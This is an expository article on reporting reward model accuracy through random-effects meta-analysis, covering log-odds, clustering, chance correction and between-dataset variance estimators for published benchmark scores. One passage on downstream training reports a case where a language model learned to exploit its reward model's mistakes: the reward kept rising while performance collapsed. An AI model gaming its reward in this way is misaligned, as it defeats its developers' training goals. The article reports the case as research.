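# Reporting reward model generalization with meta-analysis

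## Reward models, preference datasets and meta-analysis

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for the response's quality. Developers of large language models use these scores in place of human judgement during training, when there are far too many responses for people to rate. Researchers usually rank reward models by their average accuracy over a handful of test sets. They can also report the same results using meta-analysis, a set of statistical methods that medical researchers use to combine clinical trials. They treat each test set as one study, estimate how much a model's accuracy varies between test sets, and derive a range in which its accuracy on a new test set is likely to fall.

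### What a reward model does

Reward models learn from preference datasets. A preference dataset is a set of prompts, each with two or more responses, of which one or more are labeled as better. Most often, each prompt has one "chosen" and one "rejected" response. The labels come from human raters, automatic checks against a known answer, or other language models.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the standard training recipe, which rests on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, the probability that y₁ beats y₂ is

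P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)].

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible, by minimising the loss log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)) averaged over all pairs. A chosen response that scores 2 units higher than the rejected one has a predicted 88% chance of being preferred. The loss is then 0.13, compared with 2.13 if the chosen response scores 2 units lower. Only the difference between the two scores affects the loss, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and a score of 3 from one reward model cannot be compared with a score of 3 from another. Most tests therefore use only the order in which a model ranks the responses.

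Developers now use reward models alongside other training methods. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, into instruction tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Verifiable rewards require no reward model because a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. Preference fine-tuning covers what a program cannot check, such as style, by training the language model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that simple rules often fail to capture complex human preferences. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates N responses and the system keeps the one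 with the highest score.

Reward models have two main designs. A scalar reward model outputs only a number. Liu and colleagues trained eight of these, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on 26 million preference pairs. A generative reward model writes a critique and then gives a rating, or simply names the better of two responses. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes generative models as more robust, easier to interpret, and most useful in general domains where no reference answer exists. They also need more computation. Critiques in one of the paper's experiments averaged between about 3,500 and 4,400 tokens (word fragments), while a scalar model generates no text. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests its own generative model in both preference fine-tuning and best-of-N sampling. For reference, it also lists two strong general-purpose language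 models, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, which averaged 87.2% and 86.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 79.4% for the best dedicated reward model listed.

### How researchers report accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Guessing gives 50%. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct response gets the top score among N, and guessing gives 1/N. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, reports both, using one chosen and three rejected responses per prompt for best-of-N. The handling of ties also matters. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the two PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) benchmarks, leaves out every comparison that the human rater called a tie.

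A benchmark is one or more published preference datasets that researchers use for testing. Seven benchmarks recur in the literature. The descriptions here follow Liu and colleagues and Malik and colleagues, and the sizes of RMB and RM-Bench come from *Reason Only When Needed* (2026).

- **RewardBench**: 2,985 pairs from 23 sources, covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. It was the first benchmark for reward models.
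- **RewardBench 2**: 1,865 prompts in six domains, most of them new and written by people, usually with one correct response among four.
- **PPE Preference**: about 16,000 pairs with votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots.
- **PPE Correctness**: 32 responses to each prompt, with prompts from five existing tests that have checkable answers, among them mathematics, programming and science.
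- **RMB**: 25,845 test items across 49 everyday tasks, on helpfulness and harmlessness, with ratings by GPT-4 and human verification.
- **RM-Bench**: 1,327 items on chat, safety, mathematics and code, with small differences in content and, at the hardest level, a better style for the wrong response.
- **JudgeBench**: pairs with an objectively correct answer, on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, originally for language models acting as judges.

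Results tables usually have a row for each reward model, with its benchmark scores followed by their unweighted mean. Two rows from the table by Liu and colleagues, transposed here, show how much information the mean can leave out. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 94.4 | 80.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.7 | 59.6 |
| PPE Preference | 52.3 | 61.8 |
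| PPE Correctness | 54.8 | 56.4 |
| RMB | 53.4 | 66.6 |
| RM-Bench | 65.9 | 66.9 |
| JudgeBench | 57.5 | 62.1 |
| Mean | 65.0 | 64.9 |

QRM-Gemma-2-27B and RM-Mistral-7B have about the same mean score. But QRM-Gemma-2-27B leads by 17 points on RewardBench 2, trails by 13 on RMB, and does barely better than chance on PPE Preference. Its scores span 42 points, compared with about 25 for RM-Mistral-7B. These spans are only a rough measure because the benchmarks do not all share one scale; random guessing gives 25% on most of RewardBench 2, for example. Still, someone about to use either model on a new kind of prompt would want to know how widely its scores vary.

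The mean also depends on which benchmarks are included and how they are scored. Zhang and colleagues average five benchmarks, counting PPE as one, and Su and colleagues average 16 subsets of eight benchmark suites. An older scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, averages 69.1% in Liu and colleagues' table and 76.5% in Zhang and colleagues' table. Restricting Liu and colleagues' average to the benchmarks Zhang and colleagues use, with the two PPE scores averaged, raises it only to 71.7%. The rest of the gap comes from different scores on the same benchmarks. On RewardBench 2 the model gets 71.8% in one paper and 79.7% in the other, probably because Zhang and colleagues report pairwise accuracy throughout. The overall RewardBench 2 score is itself an unweighted mean over six domains with between 102 and 495 prompts each, so a prompt in the smallest domain counts almost five times as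 much as one in the largest.

Some papers do report a margin of error. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for each model's accuracy in each of its domains, computed over 767 to 1,074 pairs, and the intervals reach roughly 3 points either way. They reflect sampling variance, the uncertainty that comes from having a finite number of items in one dataset, so a bigger dataset of the same kind would shrink them. They don't measure how much accuracy would change on a different kind of dataset, and in the table above that change reaches tens of points. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, doesn't include accuracy on an untested dataset in its list of quantities whose uncertainty researchers may report. The list consists of a reward parameter, the probability that one response beats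 another, a ranking of models, and the value of a policy (the behaviour that training produces).

### How meta-analysis works

The statistician Gene Glass coined the word "meta-analysis" in 1976 to mean the analysis of analyses. Karl Pearson had already pooled several studies of typhoid inoculation in 1904. The analyst collects studies that address the same question and records an effect size and its sampling variance from each. The effect size summarizes the study's result, such as the average drop in blood pressure under a drug. The combined estimate is a weighted mean of the effect sizes, with more weight on studies with smaller sampling variances.

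How much more weight depends on an assumption about the truth behind the studies. Under a common-effect model (many texts call it a fixed-effect model) there is one true effect, and results differ only through sampling error. Study k then gets the weight 1/vₖ, where vₖ is its sampling variance. Under a random-effects model each study has its own true effect, drawn from a distribution:

observed effectₖ = μ + ζₖ + εₖ.

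Here μ is the mean of the true effects, ζₖ is the difference between study k's true effect and that mean, and εₖ is sampling error. The between-study variance, τ², is the variance of ζₖ. Its square root, τ, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the effect. Study k's weight becomes 1/(vₖ + τ²).

A common effect across datasets is implausible for reward models. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 94.4% on RewardBench and 52.3% on PPE Preference. Sampling error cannot explain this 42-point gap, because the standard error due to the limited number of pairs is only about half a point on each benchmark.

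The choice of meta-analytic model also changes the average. Suppose a reward model has an accuracy near 70% on two datasets, one with 16,000 pairs and one with 1,000. The standard errors are about 0.4 and 1.4 points. Under a common-effect model, the large dataset gets 16 times the weight of the small one. If true accuracies vary between datasets with a τ of 10 points, the ratio falls to about 1.02, because sampling error is a tiny part of the total variance. The pooled mean is then close to the plain average that leaderboards already report, so a meta-analysis would mostly add τ and the predictions that an analyst can make from it.

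### From clinical trials to preference datasets

The translation is nearly word for word:

| Meta-analysis of clinical trials | Meta-analysis for one reward model |
|---|---|
| Trial | Preference dataset |
| Patients | Response pairs or prompts |
| Effect size | Accuracy |
| Between-study variance | Between-dataset variance, τ² |
| Effect to expect in a new setting | Accuracy to expect on an untested dataset |

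The main difference is the effect size, which in a trial normally compares treated and untreated patients, whereas accuracy is a single proportion. Proportions can still be pooled without much difficulty. *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing* (2026) pooled the overall accuracy of models in 20 studies of satellite and aerial data, and found a mean of 0.89 with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 0.93. Differences between studies made up 64% of the total variance, and sampling error a negligible part. Because those studies used different models on different data, the variance between them reflects both. With reward models, the analyst can run the same model on every dataset, so the remaining differences come from the datasets and how they are scored.

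*Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis* (2026) comes closer to this design. It applied one method for grading a speech disorder to eight collections of recordings in several languages. It treated each collection as a study and used the correlation between the method's output and the disorder's severity as the effect size. The expected correlation was negative, and a new collection would most likely show a negative one. But for two of the speech features, the range for a new collection also included positive values, so the method's output might rise with severity instead of falling.

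A reward model leaderboard doesn't show what accuracy a user should expect on an untested dataset. A developer who wants to score legal advice in Portuguese, for example, may find no benchmark for it. The developer needs a prediction interval, which gives a range for accuracy on a single new dataset. A confidence interval around the mean describes the average over many datasets, and its width shrinks towards zero as researchers test more of them. Because a prediction interval includes τ, it stays wide however many datasets researchers test, as long as accuracy really does vary between them.

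All of this depends on exchangeability, the assumption that before seeing any results, we have no information that distinguishes the new dataset from those already tested. *Bayesian Complete-Pooling in Cross-Subject Classification for Motor Imagery Electroencephalogram* (2026), a paper on classifying brain recordings, states this as the requirement that the size of ζₖ in the model above not depend on which study k is. The assumption is often doubtful for clinical trials, and it may be more doubtful for benchmarks because their builders choose the prompts deliberately, often to make them hard.

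As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the full analysis for reward models, which would put the scores on a common scale, estimate τ and compute a prediction interval. The closest work is in related areas. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) applies a random-effects meta-analysis to differences between emotion classifiers on ten datasets. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance in AI agent leaderboards into components. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds prediction intervals for a model's rank on a new task. For reward models, the full table by Liu and colleagues is public and has scores for 34 models on all seven benchmarks. That is enough to work through the method for any one of those models, although seven datasets are few for estimating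 a variance.

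## Choosing the outcome and putting benchmark scores on one scale

The first step in a meta-analysis of reward models is to turn published accuracies into effect sizes with sampling variances. Results tables usually leave out the variances, so the analyst must calculate them from the accuracies and the numbers of test items. The analyst must also choose a scale and decide which benchmarks are similar enough to combine. Accuracy may be the wrong outcome, since developers mostly care about how a reward model affects a language model's answers.

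### From accuracy to log-odds

If a reward model gets a proportion p of n independent items right, the sampling variance of p is p(1 − p)/n. An accuracy of 80% on 1,000 items has a standard error (the square root of that variance) of about 1.3 percentage points.

Percentage scores are hard to compare near 100% because they can't go any higher. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, an experimental model by Liu and colleagues, averages 88.6% on the seven benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points across them. A score two standard deviations above that mean would be above 100%, which is impossible. A one-point gain also removes a larger share of the errors near the top of the scale than in the middle. The experimental model improves on the standard version from 96.4% to 97.8% on RewardBench and from 77.3% to 79.8% on PPE Preference. The gain on RewardBench is smaller in points, but it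 removes 39% of the errors, compared with 11% on PPE Preference.

A common remedy is to pool log-odds instead of percentages:

y = ln(p / (1 − p)), with sampling variance v = 1 / (n p(1 − p)).

The variance formula comes from the slope of the curve, which is 1/(p(1 − p)). Multiplying p(1 − p)/n by the square of that slope gives v. An accuracy of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39, 95% has 2.94 and 99% has 4.60. Log-odds have no upper limit, and any value converts back to an accuracy between 0 and 100% through p = eʸ/(1 + eʸ). On this scale, the experimental model's gain is 0.51 on RewardBench and 0.15 on PPE Preference.

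The formula fails for a perfect score, whose log-odds are infinite. Perfect scores happen on small subsets. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, got 100% on JudgeBench's coding questions, and there appear to be only 42 of them. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the counts of both right and wrong answers, which gives log-odds of ln(42.5/0.5), or 4.44, with a large variance of about 2.

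Log-odds have a drawback too, because they stretch the top of the scale. A benchmark on which a model scores 96% is further from the others in log-odds than in percentages. The variation an analyst finds between datasets therefore depends partly on the choice of scale, and the final results are worth converting back to percentages.

### Repeated comparisons and wrong labels

Both variance formulas assume that the items are independent, which is false for many preference datasets. *RMGAP* has 1,097 instances, each with four responses and twelve prompts. Every prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, so each instance yields 36 pairwise comparisons, for a total of 39,492. But the 36 comparisons reuse the same four responses, and some of the prompts are paraphrases of one another. A reward model that scores one response too high or too low will therefore tend to get several comparisons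 wrong together.

Statisticians handle this with a design effect. If each cluster contains m comparisons and the outcomes of any two in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With clusters of 36 and an illustrative ρ of 0.2, the factor is 8. The 39,492 comparisons then carry as much information as about 4,900 independent ones, and the standard error for an accuracy of 70% rises from 0.23 to 0.65 points. Estimating ρ requires the result for every item, which leaderboards rarely publish. An analyst without those results can cautiously use the number of prompts or instances as n.

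In *R-Align*, a paper on generative reward models, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead split each RewardBench 2 prompt into three pairs, matching the correct response with each of the three wrong ones, and assumed that the pairs were independent. With one domain left out, this turns 1,763 prompts into 5,289 pairs. Splitting the prompts doesn't bias the accuracy, but a standard error based on 5,289 pairs would be too small by a factor of up to 1.7.

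Wrong labels are a different problem, because more data doesn't reduce it. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong at random. A reward model that is truly right with probability a will then have an observed accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 15% of labels were wrong, a perfect model would score 85%, and a model that scored 77.3% would have a true accuracy of 89%. A low score on a noisy dataset may therefore reflect errors in the labels as much as errors by the model.

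Nobody knows e exactly for most benchmarks, but some evidence suggests it can be large. Liu and colleagues measured how well different labelling methods agreed with human judgement on their training data. Ordinary human annotation had 81% agreement on objective pairs and 76% on subjective ones, while their combination of human labels, language models and retrieved examples had 93% and 84%. Malik and colleagues had two language models check the factuality questions in RewardBench 2 and discarded the roughly 30% on which the models disagreed, which probably left cleaner labels but also easier questions. Where the labels are votes by chatbot users, as in PPE Preference, there may be no correct label, so accuracy is best read as agreement with those users.

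### Formats with different guessing rates

A score of 75% is halfway from chance to a perfect score when the reward model chooses between two responses, and two thirds of the way when it chooses among four. RewardBench 2 mostly uses four responses, while RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench use pairs.

*RMGAP* shows how much the format matters, because it scores the same responses in pairs and in sets of four. The leading scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, gets 70.0% of the pairwise comparisons right but ranks the right response first among four only 49.2% of the time. If the three comparisons for each prompt were independent, the second figure would be 0.70³, or 34%. It is higher because all three comparisons include the same right response, which tends to beat the other three when it gets a high score.

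RewardBench 2 has a similar gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, scores 90.1% on the pairs that Lai and colleagues made from the benchmark and 79.5% in the original format used by Malik and colleagues. Some of the difference may come from how the two groups prompted the model. Malik and colleagues prompted each generative model in two ways, once to pick the best of four responses and once to rate each response, and reported the higher score.

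In both formats, the Ties domain of RewardBench 2 has a weighted score instead of a plain accuracy, so the variance formula p(1 − p)/n doesn't apply to it. Each of its 102 questions has several valid answers, such as the colors of the rainbow. The score combines whether every valid answer scores above every invalid one and whether the gap between valid and invalid answers is wider than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored valid answers. Dropping the domain can also change a comparison between models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B leads the older INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B by 1.7 points on the full benchmark (78.2% to 76.5%) and by 4.7 points without Ties.

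One remedy for different formats is chance correction. If g is the guessing rate, the corrected accuracy is

p* = (p − g) / (1 − g),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores 76.5% on RewardBench 2 and 75.4% on RM-Bench, which looks like equal performance. After correction the scores are 69% and 51%. The log-odds of the corrected accuracy are ln((p − g)/(1 − p)), and their sampling variance is

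p(1 − g)² / (n(p − g)²(1 − p)).

Chance correction has three weaknesses. First, it assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, but reward models can be systematically misled. On the hardest level of RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the better style, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scores 42.1%, so its corrected accuracy is negative and has no log-odds. Second, the variance rises sharply near the guessing rate. QRM-Gemma-2-27B's score of 52.3% on PPE Preference has a standard error of 0.016 in ordinary log-odds and 0.18 after correction. Third, the correction doesn't make the formats equivalent. On RMGAP, corrected accuracy is 40% for pairwise and 32% for best-of-four, which leaves a gap of 8 points, down from 21 before correction.

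It is safer to analyze each format separately, or to convert all the scores to pairwise comparisons where item-level results allow it. But with only seven benchmarks, each separate analysis would include few datasets. A reasonable compromise is to analyze all seven together, then repeat the analysis on the pairwise benchmarks alone to see whether the conclusion changes.

### Scores for three reward models

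The following table shows the scores Liu and colleagues reported for three scalar reward models. Skywork-Llama and Skywork-Qwen are short for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which they trained. INF-ORM is INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which had the highest average among the earlier open models they tested. Accuracies are percentages.

| Benchmark | Items | Guessing rate | Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | INF-ORM |
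|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 50% | 96.4 | 93.7 | 95.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | mostly 25% | 84.1 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| PPE Preference | 16,000 | 50% | 77.3 | 70.6 | 64.2 |
| PPE Correctness | 2,500 (assumed) | 50% if pairwise | 83.4 | 75.1 | 64.4 |
| RMB | 25,845 | mixed | 86.4 | 81.2 | 70.5 |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 | 50% | 92.8 | 82.6 | 75.4 |
| JudgeBench | 350 (inferred) | 50% | 80.0 | 73.4 | 70.2 |
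| Mean | | | 85.8 | 79.3 | 73.8 |

The item counts for JudgeBench and PPE Correctness are estimates. The JudgeBench estimate is 350 pairs, because almost all of the subset scores that Liu and colleagues list fit subsets of 154, 98, 56 and 42 pairs. The PPE Correctness estimate is based on an assumed 500 or so prompts for each of its five source tests. The RMB score appears to combine formats, since Skywork-Llama gets 82.5% on the best-of-N part and 86.4% overall.

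Applying the formulas to these numbers gives the log-odds below, with standard errors in parentheses and no chance correction.

| Benchmark | Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | INF-ORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 3.29 (0.10) | 2.70 (0.08) | 2.97 (0.08) |
| RewardBench 2 | 1.67 (0.06) | 1.28 (0.06) | 1.18 (0.05) |
| PPE Preference | 1.23 (0.02) | 0.88 (0.02) | 0.58 (0.02) |
| PPE Correctness | 1.61 (0.05) | 1.10 (0.05) | 0.59 (0.04) |
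| RMB | 1.85 (0.02) | 1.46 (0.02) | 0.87 (0.01) |
| RM-Bench | 2.56 (0.11) | 1.56 (0.07) | 1.12 (0.06) |
| JudgeBench | 1.39 (0.13) | 1.02 (0.12) | 0.86 (0.12) |

These standard errors are approximate, and most are probably too small, partly because several benchmarks average over subsets of unequal size. JudgeBench's 80.0% for Skywork-Llama is the unweighted mean of four subset scores; the accuracy over all 350 pairs is about 78.6%. On RewardBench 2, accounting for the six domains, with Ties treated as if it were an accuracy, raises Skywork-Llama's standard error from 0.06 to 0.08. Accounting for clustering would raise the standard errors further, especially on RM-Bench, whose score averages over three levels of difficulty.

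The standard errors only need to be approximate. Skywork-Llama's log-odds range from 1.23 to 3.29 across benchmarks, and its largest standard error is 0.13. If PPE Correctness had half the assumed number of prompts, the standard error there would rise from 0.05 to 0.08. Even if every standard error were doubled, sampling error would not explain most of the variation between benchmarks.

### One model's accuracy or the difference between two

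The table can support two analyses. If someone already has a reward model and wants to know its accuracy on a new dataset, the effect size is the model's log-odds. If they are choosing between two models and want to know which will do better and by how much, the effect size is the difference between the models' log-odds on the same dataset.

The difference between two models' scores usually varies less across benchmarks than the scores themselves, because a hard or badly labelled dataset lowers both. Skywork-Llama's log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.73 across the seven benchmarks, but its lead over Skywork-Qwen has a standard deviation of only 0.23 and is positive on every benchmark. The table is therefore stronger evidence about which of the two is better than about how accurate either will be on a new benchmark. Some pairs are less consistent. Skywork-Llama's lead over INF-ORM ranges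 from 1.3 points on RewardBench to 19.0 on PPE Correctness.

Both models answer the same items, so their errors are related, and the correct sampling variance depends on how often they disagree. If only model A is right on b items and only model B is right on c items, the variance of the difference in accuracy is

[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n.

On RewardBench, Skywork-Llama gets 3.6% of items wrong and INF-ORM gets 4.9% wrong. The standard error of the 1.3-point difference is 0.21 points if INF-ORM fails on every item that Skywork-Llama fails on, and 0.53 points if they never fail on the same item. Published tables don't report how many items only one of the two models gets wrong (b and c), so an analyst has to rerun the models or treat their errors as independent. Assuming independence normally overstates the standard error, because reward models tend to fail on the same items.

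### Whether accuracy predicts useful results

A reward model's downstream performance is the quality of the answers that result from using it for selection or training. If accuracy didn't predict downstream performance, even a careful meta-analysis of accuracy would be useful to few people.

The evidence is fairly good for selection. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-N sampling. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question from seven existing tests, covering mathematics, code, factual knowledge and instruction following. Each reward model then picked one answer per question. The correlation between a reward model's average on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its picks was 0.87. A high correlation is expected because RewardBench 2 and best-of-N sampling both test whether the best response gets the top score.

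The setup favored a high correlation. The 113 reward models varied widely in quality and included many that the researchers trained. The researchers also chose a fairly weak language model to write the answers. Stronger language models got so many answers right that the choice among answers mattered less, and results on the different tests no longer correlated well with each other.

The results differ for training. The same group used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Some of their results are below, grouped by type of reward model.

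| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately or otherwise poor | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The most accurate reward model, with 72.9% on RewardBench 2, barely improved the language model. One with 49.8% raised the language model's score to 60.2. Malik and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to lineage. A reward model worked much better in training when it started from the same model family as the language model being trained. Lineage had no such effect on best-of-N sampling, where the three Llama-based reward models gave the best results of all 17.

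Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between accuracy and the result of training is 0.72. Without the three poor models, it is −0.72. Both figures follow from the published table, but neither is a general fact about reward models. The first is positive because very bad reward models do damage, and the second is negative because the most accurate models here happened to have the wrong lineage. Among the nine well-matched models, there is no clear relationship. Training seems to require a reward model with decent accuracy but to benefit little from accuracy beyond that.

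Lai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with generative reward models. They used PPO to train another language model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it when a reward model preferred its answer to a reference answer. Two of the reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, were almost equally accurate. They scored 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset, and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE Preference. Training with Qwen3-14B improved the language model. With RRM-32B, the reward kept rising while performance on other tests collapsed, a sign that the language model had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

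Across all the reward models compared, accuracy's correlation with downstream performance was 0.37 on HelpSteer3, 0.38 on RewardBench 2 and 0.22 on PPE Preference. A stricter measure, which also required the written reasoning to match a reference explanation, had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96. That measure can't be used for scalar models, which write no reasoning. It also relies on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to write the reference explanations and judge the match.

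The paper names only about seven reward models in this comparison, so these correlations are imprecise. With seven models, a correlation of 0.38 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.9. The models' accuracies on HelpSteer3 were also all between 73% and 76%, and a correlation tends to be weak when one variable hardly varies. The contrast between Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B is stronger evidence than the correlations because it shows directly that equal accuracy can lead to opposite results.

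*Personalized RewardBench* offers thin evidence for its claim that the benchmark predicts downstream performance well. It compares six scalar reward models, using a very small language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and downstream performance was 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier personalized datasets. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The paper's narrow confidence intervals are for each model's accuracy, not for the correlation.

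*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Its judges check an answer against a list of weighted criteria, and the weighted total becomes the reward. One judge was a simple classifier that used the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the other was an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts. On a fixed set of science answers, the small judge agreed better with labels from GPT-4o, scoring 0.835 against 0.609 on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. Training with the small judge as the reward also improved a language model's score more, from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 for the large judge.

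Here the more accurate judge did produce the better language model, though a 23-point advantage in agreement led to only a 5-point advantage after training. The reason is hard to identify with only two judges, which also differed in other ways. The small judge had learned from GPT-4o's labels and gave probabilities as rewards, while the large one gave yes-or-no verdicts. A graded reward may be easier to learn from, regardless of its accuracy.

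Accuracy is therefore a reasonable outcome for a meta-analysis if the aim is to predict how well a reward model will rank responses or how useful it will be for selecting them. But it is a poor substitute for testing a reward model in training. A range for accuracy on a new dataset shouldn't be read as a range for the quality of a model trained with the reward model.

### What a meta-analysis of downstream results would need

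Researchers could instead pool downstream results, such as the correlations between accuracy and downstream performance. The usual method transforms each correlation r into ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(k − 3) for k reward models. The standard error is about 0.10 for the 113 models in the best-of-N experiment by Malik and colleagues, and 0.5 for a study with seven models. An average of these correlations would be hard to interpret, because they depend heavily on which reward models a researcher includes, as the change from 0.72 to −0.72 shows.

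A better effect size would be a language model's score after training with a particular reward model minus its score before training. Each study would have to report the starting score, the number of test questions and the results of several training runs with different random seeds. Without repeated runs, we can't separate the effect of the reward model from chance. The score would also have to come from a stopping point fixed in advance. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint over a variety of training settings, which is sensible for finding what a reward model can achieve but gives an optimistic estimate of what a user would get.

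The largest gap is in the choice of language models. Malik and colleagues, Lai and colleagues, and *Personalized RewardBench* each report training only one language model, and the language models, reward models, tests and training methods all differ between papers. To estimate how much the gain varies, researchers would need to train several language models from different families with each of several reward models. That would also show how far the lineage effect extends beyond Tulu and Llama.

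## Estimating the variance between datasets

For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-Llama in the tables above), the seven log-odds have a mean of 1.94 (an accuracy of 87%) and a standard deviation of 0.73. Almost all of that spread reflects real differences between benchmarks. The between-dataset variance, τ², measures these differences. The values of τ below are illustrative, calculated from the scores Liu and colleagues reported and the item counts tabulated above.

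### The random-effects model

For log-odds, the random-effects model from the first section has two levels:

yₖ = θₖ + εₖ, where εₖ ~ N(0, vₖ)

θₖ = μ + ζₖ, where ζₖ ~ N(0, τ²)

Here yₖ is the observed log-odds on dataset k, θₖ is the true log-odds, and N(0, v) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. The observed log-odds have variance vₖ + τ². We know each vₖ approximately from the number of items, so we can estimate τ² from the variance left over.

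The quickest estimate, called the Hedges-Olkin estimator, is the ordinary variance of the seven log-odds minus their average sampling variance. For Skywork-Llama that is 0.534 − 0.007 = 0.527, and its square root gives a τ of 0.73. Sampling error makes up only about 1% of the variance, so even the plain standard deviation is a good approximation of τ. *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis* (Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues, 2015) compares Hedges-Olkin with 15 other estimators and notes that few people use it despite its simplicity.

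### Cochran's Q and the DerSimonian-Laird formula

Most software starts from Cochran's Q, a weighted sum of squared distances from the weighted mean ȳ:

Q = Σ wₖ(yₖ − ȳ)², where wₖ = 1/vₖ.

If a reward model had the same true accuracy on all k datasets, Q would average k − 1. With seven datasets, it would average 6 and exceed 12.6 only 5% of the time. For Skywork-Llama, Q is about 962. Doubling every standard error would still leave Q at about 240.

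Q is usually much less decisive with so few studies. It gives a clear answer for these seven benchmarks only because each one has so many items. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* describes Q as not very informative for meta-analyses of three to seven studies, the range of median sizes it cites from summaries of the Cochrane Library, a collection of medical reviews.

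The DerSimonian-Laird formula, the default in many programs, converts Q into an estimate of τ²:

τ² = max{0, [Q − (k − 1)] / [Σwₖ − Σwₖ²/Σwₖ]}.

The numerator is how much Q exceeds what sampling error would produce, and the denominator converts that excess to the log-odds scale. Negative results become zero. For Skywork-Llama the formula gives 956/4,100 = 0.233, so τ is 0.48, a third lower than the 0.73 the quick method gives from the same data.

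The weights cause the difference. Because wₖ depends only on sampling variance, the two largest benchmarks, RMB and PPE Preference, get 87% of the total weight. Their log-odds, 1.85 and 1.23, are fairly close together. RewardBench, at 3.29, is far from both but gets less than 2% of the weight. The formula therefore in effect estimates the variance from two datasets. If their log-odds had happened to be further apart, the estimate could have been too high instead.

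Veroniki and colleagues note that the formula is unbiased if the sampling variances are known and negative values are allowed, but that it becomes inefficient when studies differ in size, particularly when τ² is large. In some simulations, it also underestimated a large τ². Reward model benchmarks range from a few hundred items to more than 25,000, and their results differ far more than sampling error would explain, so the formula suits them poorly.

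### Restricted maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood picks the values of μ and τ² that make the observed log-odds most probable. It tends to underestimate τ² when there are few datasets, because it measures the spread around a mean that it has fitted to the same data. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects for this, much as dividing by k − 1 instead of k corrects an ordinary variance. The REML estimate satisfies

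τ² = Σ wₖ²[(yₖ − μ̂)² − vₖ] / Σ wₖ² + 1/Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is now 1/(vₖ + τ²) and μ̂ is the mean calculated with those weights. Since τ² appears on both sides, the software starts with a guess, calculates the right-hand side, and repeats with the result until it stops changing. A negative value again becomes zero.

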